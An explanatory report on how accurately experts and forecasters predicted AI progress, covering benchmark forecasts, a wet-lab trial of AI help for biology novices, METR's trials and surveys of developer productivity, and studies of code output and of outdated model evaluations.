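The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise the cybersecurity rating from low to medium and 65% for the autonomy rating, and it raised both. They gave a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, but it raised that rating too. These outcomes are a weaker check on the forecasts than test scores are, because a company can raise a rating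 as a precaution.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. In November and December 2025 it asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed. It concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

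That gap is smaller than the dates suggest. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models before it had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so they were off by three. Their forecast was clearly too low, but on a test that small, a single new model can make several years of forecast progress.

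The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, rest on a broader set of tasks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any model by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result was already above the public's forecast and within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The forecasts can't be scored until the year ends, but they could no longer turn out to be far too high.

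The experts' median answers also imply an oddly abrupt slowdown around New Year 2027. To get from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. But the experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which would mean doubling only every 29 to 39 months from 2027 on, less than a quarter of the earlier pace. The experts may not have intended this, since they answered two separate questions and the two medians may come from different people. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

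### Surveys that came out about right

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt as evidence that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks. The mid-2022 results support this, since the forecasters he had commissioned expected a score of about 13% on MATH and the best model scored 50%. A year later, however, the best score was 69.6%, below the median forecast of 76.3% on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, according to its page for *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The Metaculus crowd had given a 50% chance that the score would fall between 70.7% and 79.5%, so the result was just below that range.

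Forecasts from an older survey look even more accurate. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a school history essay. Scott Alexander checked their answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The scientists had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI still couldn't beat the best human players.

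Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different scientists, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than the scientists had forecast and none later. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had forecast to be four to ten years away. The scientists also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. For example, they expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

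Alexander suspects that many scientists pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if the scientists had kept to the same delay. If he is right, the first survey was accurate partly by luck, since someone who always says "in six or seven years" about school essays would have been right in 2016 but wrong in 2022.

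The AI Digest survey is better evidence that people can forecast test scores, because both the respondents' medians and their ranges were about right. But it covers only one year, and the same few models produced most of the results.

### Why most of the forecasts were low

Some forecasters based their predictions on AI models that were already out of date. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% that same summer, up from a previous best of 7%. The superforecasters had evidently not taken this result into account, and they later raised their forecasts considerably.

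The AI Digest survey is close to an experiment because OpenAI announced o3 while people were still answering, raising the best known score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was about 10% too high. Early respondents may have differed from late ones, but an effect this large probably came mostly from the news.

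Even an up-to-date figure can quickly become outdated. In April 2026 the expert panel started from the latest available record, 1.5 hours, and METR replaced it within three weeks. Reliance on old models also doesn't explain why forecasters so often expected less progress than the existing trend implied. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the 38 questions were about things that hardly change, which favored the rule. Epoch AI thinks that people underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they argued from how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the trend.

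The effect of inexperience with the newest models is harder to determine. The institute's summaries describe its panelists' professions but not how they used AI, so readers can't use them to compare heavy users with the rest. The differences between groups are consistent with inexperience having mattered, though. AI Digest's respondents, who followed the field closely, forecast benchmark scores well. In the tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, though the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The scientists of 2022 expected to wait until 2025 for a program that writes simple sorting code, and they would hardly have expected that if they had tried the models that already did it.

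But these groups also faced different questions. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting two or three years ahead, which left more time for surprises. Experience would also have been of limited help to the biosecurity panel, because OpenAI didn't release o3 to the public until April 2025, after the survey. The respondents could have learned only how good its predecessors were.

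Benchmarks may also be easier than the skills people associate with them. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A biologist asked when AI will match a team of virologists probably imagines something broader, a machine that can do a virologist's job. Likewise, many AI Digest respondents thought a high Cybench score would mean that an AI was a dangerous hacker, so they expected companies to avoid reporting one. RE-Bench was designed to track AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most real research.

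If people forecast the skill and researchers then score the test, the forecasts will be too low for the test, and they could still be too high for the skill. Forecasters did make the opposite error about a laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices less than they had expected, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

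In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't, some of them closer to ordinary life. In August she judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, where several systems had a perfect score at that summer's Olympiad. But it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had listed among the unlikely tasks, and she wasn't sure that it could manage a child's birthday party. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes also makes them easier for AI. Her review gives some support to the idea that tests overstate what AI can do, although the scoring relied on her own judgement and that of two AI models.

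She had also forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was clearly too low, though no measurement had shown that yet. She had pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

The idea that only tests are easy for AI doesn't explain the growth in revenue, which comes from paying customers. AI Digest's respondents were about as optimistic about AI as any group of forecasters, but they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. One possible reason is that customers will pay for a model that does a few parts of a job well, so revenue can grow quickly while models remain far from mastering the whole job.

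## Forecasts of a laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

Experts underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The evidence for the overestimate comes from a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. Biosecurity specialists worry that AI could give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Before the trial, they had judged this risk mostly from written tests, because the few hands-on studies were small or short.

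### The trial and its nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had done no more than two weeks of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, the model that had matched the virologists. The filters that normally screen biology questions were off. Participants worked independently in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code.

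Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The organisers had registered this comparison in advance as their main measure, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The trial had so few successes that one more in the AI group would have made the two groups' success rates practically equal. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time and a tripling 73%.

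The same nine successes are much better evidence about absolute rates. If 27% of novices could complete the tasks with AI, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. If the true rate were 16%, that would happen about once in 280. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for AI's effect runs from a ten-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a seven-point increase. The trial therefore rules out a large gain in percentage points but not a doubling of a very low success rate.

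Participants had more successes on the individual tasks. The table shows the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain summary of the trial.

| Task | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
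| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

If success at each core task were independent of success at the others, only about 1% of the group without AI and 2% of the AI group would have completed all three. The actual rates were higher, so the same able people must have tended to succeed at several tasks. The main result therefore depends heavily on which group a few of these people happened to be in.

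After seeing how rare successes were, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32. These figures deserve less weight than the registered comparison because analysts who have seen the data can choose among many models, though the alternatives they tried gave similar pooled results. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the steps follow one another, so a lead at an early step tends to carry over to later ones.

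### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The next table compares their median forecasts with the result and the organisers' planning assumption.

| | Without AI | Times too high | With AI | Times too high | Implied uplift in points | Implied uplift as a factor |
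| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 1.8 | 27% | 5.2 | +15 | 2.25 |
| Virologists | 30% | 4.5 | 40% | 7.7 | +10 | 1.33 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 1.2 | 16% | 3.1 | +8 | 2.0 |
| Organisers' assumption | 18.8% | 2.8 | 40.4% | 7.8 | +21.6 | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | | 5.2% | | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The uplift is only implied, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

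Every forecast of uplift in the table was too high in percentage points, although the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points was only just outside the range consistent with the trial's results. When uplift is expressed as a factor, all the forecasts fall inside the trial's very wide interval. The overall forecast for people without AI was also less wrong than it looks, because a true success rate of 12% would still produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

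The organisers based their assumption on expert advice and pilot tests, and used it to calculate that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting an effect. The assumption was far too high, so the trial was too small to answer its main question with any precision.

The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The comparison of the virologists' forecast for the AI group with everyone else's came closest to the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters came out lowest and the virologists highest more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but not strong evidence of a difference. Another hint comes from 12 questions with known answers, on which Parry and colleagues scored everyone. The best 15 respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity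 experts. If profession made no difference, a top 15 with no virologists would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, and anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some that look unlikely by chance.

### Why the virologists were furthest off

The virologists erred mostly about how well novices would do without AI. Their forecast for the AI group was 7.7 times too high, the product of a 4.5-fold overestimate of that baseline and a 1.7-fold overestimate of what AI would add. They implied a factor of 1.33 for AI's help, which was the lowest in the table and almost identical to the pooled model's later estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters, by contrast, were nearly right about novices without AI, but their factor for AI's help was 2.5 times the observed one.

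So the first explanation, that the virologists overrated novices, has been tested, but nobody asked them why they did so. They may have forgotten how long it took them to learn the work, or they may have pictured their own students, who have a supervisor nearby. Experts did not overrate novices at everything. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because it takes sterile technique and a practised eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it without AI.

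The second explanation is that forecasters treated written knowledge as practical skill. They knew that AI beat virologists on written questions and may have assumed that a novice with the same AI could do what virologists do. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, not reading, and Collins found much the same among laser builders. This account of the forecasters' reasoning is also conjecture, and it fits the virologists rather badly, since they use practical skill every day and expected AI to raise success by a smaller factor than the superforecasters did.

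There is some evidence that a lack of practical skill explains only part of the participants' failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the virology test, analysed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked closely at the DNA task, part of which is planning that needs only a computer. Of the 60 participants who got as far as requesting materials, 31 went wrong in the planning. The other 29 took a workable plan into the laboratory for their last attempt, and of these, 17 failed at the bench and 12 (41%) succeeded.

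Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of this to wrong advice from the AI models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The 41% may make the novices look more capable than they were, because people who plan well may also be better at working with their hands. The transcripts can't show whether the same people would have planned better with the internet alone, because they come only from the AI group.

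The results for single tasks also count against the simple view that AI helps less with tasks that need practical skill. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which supposedly depends on a trained eye, and not to improve the final success rate for assembling DNA, which involves more work on paper. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' inexperience as a safeguard. They are right that people use "tacit" too loosely, for any kind of know-how. Still, more than nine in ten novices in each group failed to finish the core tasks, even with eight weeks of full access to a laboratory. Most beginners would get less access than that, though a determined one might not.

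A third explanation is that superforecasters tend to predict less change than experts do. That tendency made their forecasts less accurate in the 2022 tournament, when AI test scores rose quickly, and would have made them more accurate here. This is conjecture too, but it explains both results without assuming that superforecasters understand laboratories. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more than knowledge of the field when predicting a trial, but add that one noisy result can't settle the question. Forecasters often overestimate the effects that trials will find, and they did so again in a trial with programmers.

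The trial also gave incidental evidence of how distance from AI affected participants' opinions of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Few other studies have measured what Collins called enchantment at a distance, but the participants here were beginners, and those who used AI may have started with inflated hopes.

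### How little the risk estimates moved

Parry and colleagues had also asked the forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

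That is a small change given that the forecasters' median forecast for the AI group had been five times too high, but it was mostly reasonable. The question included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, and a trial of novices provides little information about either. If novices with AI had made up, hypothetically, a third of the original 0.3%, a fall to 0.2% would mean that the forecasters now saw no risk from them. The trial also tested models from 2025, whereas the question was about 2028.

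The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions imply a somewhat larger drop. They were asked to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models and that 5% of the group without AI succeeded. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did. They had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the real trial and learned that 5% did, so to be consistent they would seem to need to cut their estimate by more than half, rather than by a third. The smaller cut makes sense because a trial of 2026 models would be better evidence about 2028 than the older trial. The forecasters' individual estimates also varied too widely for the exact size of the drop to matter, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

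In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, experts tied a fivefold rise in risk to the virology test. That rise is harder to defend after Active Site's trial, in which novices with o3 completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. The two panels were different and defined an outbreak differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But a trial in which novices do the work is much closer to the feared event than a written test is, and it should influence the estimates at least as much.

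Luca Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the earlier survey, writes for METR (2026) that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. He warns that trials may underestimate AI because participants can be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. However, Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of AI nor more images predicted success at growing cells. The trial may also overestimate what a novice could do alone with AI, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

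### Written tasks and newer models

AI helped novices far more on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, were each assigned to one condition and typically did one task. Overall, AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests the experts had taken.

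The published multiple of 4.16 makes the novices sound more competent than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most of the answers wrong. (These rounded averages give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model of the scores.) AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On the virology test, according to Hindustan Times, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The latest models are newer than those the novices used, which explains part of their lead over the novices.

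The range for written tasks starts at 2.63, just above 2.62, where the range for a typical laboratory task ends. This narrow gap deserves little weight, because accuracy on a question and success at an experiment are different outcomes, and both trials were small. But the two effects differ enough in size to need an explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when the AI is wrong, which is probably true but applies to written questions as well. A more likely reason is that a novice can copy out the AI's answer to a written question, but in a laboratory has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the AI to help. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

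By early November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and the newer evidence is all indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The benchmark does not involve novices, so predicting uplift from it would again require guessing how people would use the advice.

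Active Site intends to repeat its trial, and Righetti would like a trial every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during it. In their second survey, the forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters seem to have stayed very close to the 2025 result. If newer models give better advice, these forecasts could prove too low, as American estimates of Soviet missiles did in the years after the missile gap.

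## Forecasts of a trial of AI help for programmers

The virologists knew laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts of Active Site's trial. That is only one noisy case. An earlier trial with programmers is a better test of whether closeness to the work improves an estimate. Economists, AI researchers and the programmers themselves all forecast its result, and the programmers estimated it again after they had finished.

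### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the trial from February to June 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

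Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly allowed AI on 136 of the 246 tasks and banned it on the other 110. The tasks took two hours on average. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Because the developers had listed their tasks in advance, using AI to split one job into several or write needlessly long code could not make them look more productive.

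To estimate AI's effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the results:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

METR compared how long tasks took with and without AI allowed, adjusting for the time developers had predicted each task would take without AI. After this adjustment, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR later gave the interval around this figure as 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group had by chance received slightly harder tasks, which the adjustment corrects for.

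### What each group expected

While the trial was still running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers to forecast the result. METR described the trial's design to them, listed the projects with their size and age, and offered up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The table compares their average forecasts with those of the developers.

| Group | Expected change in time | Error in percentage points | Expected time as a ratio of actual time |
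| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | −39% | −58 | 0.51 |
| Machine-learning researchers | −38% | −57 | 0.52 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | −43 | 0.64 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | −39 | 0.67 |
| Result | +19% | | |

Both groups of outsiders expected a task that takes an hour without AI to take about 37 minutes with it. The developers expected 46 minutes, but the actual time was 71 minutes.

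Being close to the code seems to have helped, since the developers' error was about a quarter smaller than the outsiders'. Being close to AI did not help the machine-learning researchers, some of whom worked at leading AI companies. They did no better than the economists, and none of the 54 predicted a slowdown. A few extreme forecasts affect the comparison, however. The median machine-learning researcher expected a 33% reduction, which is not much further from the result than the developers' 24%.

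The LessWrong post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* argues that the trial's results varied so much that they were compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns. This variation is a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to other programmers, since even within the trial about a quarter of the developers seem to have been faster with AI. It is a weaker defence of the forecasts, because METR had asked the outsiders to predict the trial's estimate, and the developers were judging tasks they had chosen. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the bottom of METR's interval, the developers' first forecast was wrong by 26 percentage points.

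### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers' second estimate is more surprising. By then they had spent many hours working with AI and many without it, yet they changed their estimate by only four percentage points and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so one who fixes a bug with AI in 70 minutes never finds out that it would have taken an hour without it. Developers may also mistake ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they spent time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work, and they were idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

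The developers' predictions of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also knew where AI would help most, and it did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third. Overall, though, they overestimated how much time AI would save.

The developers' overoptimism about AI probably contributed to the slowdown. They didn't have to use AI, so anyone who knew when it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues count overoptimism among five likely causes. Another is that the developers relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects, which the AI models didn't have. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change.

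Lack of practice with the tool might be a further cause, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which seemed to support this. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. With both included, the estimated gain for experienced users falls from about 25% to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

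### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using agents, AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks with little supervision. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero and overlap with the interval from the first trial.

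METR thinks the estimates are unreliable mainly because certain developers and tasks never entered the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

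Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are small fixes that take two hours each, with or without AI. The other four are new features that take five hours each without AI and three with it. The result of a trial would depend on which tasks the developer submits.

| Tasks submitted | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 32 | 24 | −25% |
| Six fixes and two features | 22 | 18 | −18% |
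| Six fixes only | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that enter the trial.

Developers can also distort the result after randomisation by abandoning tasks. Some were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but abandons every feature on which METR bans AI. The tasks finished without AI are then all fixes and average 2 hours, while those finished with AI are a mix of fixes and features and average 2.4 hours, so AI seems to slow the work down by 20%. METR's correction for predicted difficulty would remove this false slowdown but still show no speed-up, because there would be no features built without AI for comparison.

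METR notes that the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But even a small amount of missing work can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical case, a quarter of the new developers' work, measured in hours without AI, never entered the trial, and AI cut the time for the rest by 4%. The overall saving would then reach 24%, the developers' forecast in the first trial, if AI cut the time for the missing quarter by 84%. A cut that large sounds implausible, though the developer who compared two hours with 20 was describing a cut of 90%.

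METR now believes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and that its new estimates are probably too low. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR bases its belief partly on conversations with participants, but developers' own impressions were wrong in the first trial. Developers' reluctance to work without AI does not prove a speed-up either, because many kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. Still, METR is probably right about the direction of the change, because both new estimates moved towards a speed-up and the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most.

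### The survey of perceived value

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three differently worded questions about how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

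Speed and value can differ because people start doing tasks that AI makes quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour when it would otherwise have taken a week, but the researcher might never have built it without AI.

Survey respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial did most of their tasks in February and March of that year. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1 divided by 0.80), but it had made them 0.84 times as fast (1 divided by 1.19). The survey asked different people about value rather than speed, so the trial doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it is a reason to doubt their memory of the period.

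METR has other reasons to doubt the survey's results. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Apart from METR's own staff and their contacts, who replied far more often, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, which would bias the survey toward larger gains. The second trial had the opposite bias because enthusiasts avoided it.

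METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking they were more realistic because they knew about the first trial, but it admits that they may have overreacted to it or may do different work. It recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who do the work. This may be good advice, because managers can compare many employees. But METR has not yet shown that managers judge better, and in the first trial the outsiders' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'.

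### Output counted at different stages

Company records show what people produced rather than what they remember producing, but the result depends on what the researcher counts. Many studies count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before merging.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use. A short trial could easily miss that later growth.

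The size of AI's effect is less certain than the doubling, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. When He and colleagues controlled strictly for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the estimated gain was 1.5 times. They also consider the company an unusually favourable setting for AI, because it did not limit spending on the tools. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers in large, mature projects.

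Employees don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the number that management counts, because the added pull requests were larger than before. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so there was no clear sign of worse code.

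In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also counted output at several later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who have adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic line completion to independent agents. Each estimate is a multiple of output without the tools.

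| What they counted | Multiple |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

A programmer who claims to be three times as productive with AI is therefore about right when counting commits, but far too optimistic when counting releases.

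Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they can't replace each other at all. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what 0.25 implies:

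Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, C is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage. All three start at 1, and the exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. With H fixed, doubling C raises Y by 21%, and increasing C without limit raises Y by only 26%. The equal weights are invented. Other weights would change the ceiling on Y, but one exists whenever the elasticity is below 1.

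More software releases don't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so any gains there would not appear.

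## Published studies that test older AI models

Many developers had switched to a newer kind of tool by the time METR tried to repeat its programming trial. Most academic studies of AI face the same problem, and few researchers try to repeat them. People may cite a study for years after companies have replaced the models it tested.

Readers often can't tell from the abstract that a result is out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes an invented but typical case. Researchers give medical cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without letting it use tools or reason step by step. The result may be sound for that model, but in the abstract they report that large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then runs a headline about "AI", and a doctor who reads the abstract or the headline concludes that AI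 can't diagnose patients.

AI companies publish newer results, but they choose which tests to report, as DeepSeek did with V4. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that without peer-reviewed studies, "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves".

### The Frontier Lag audit

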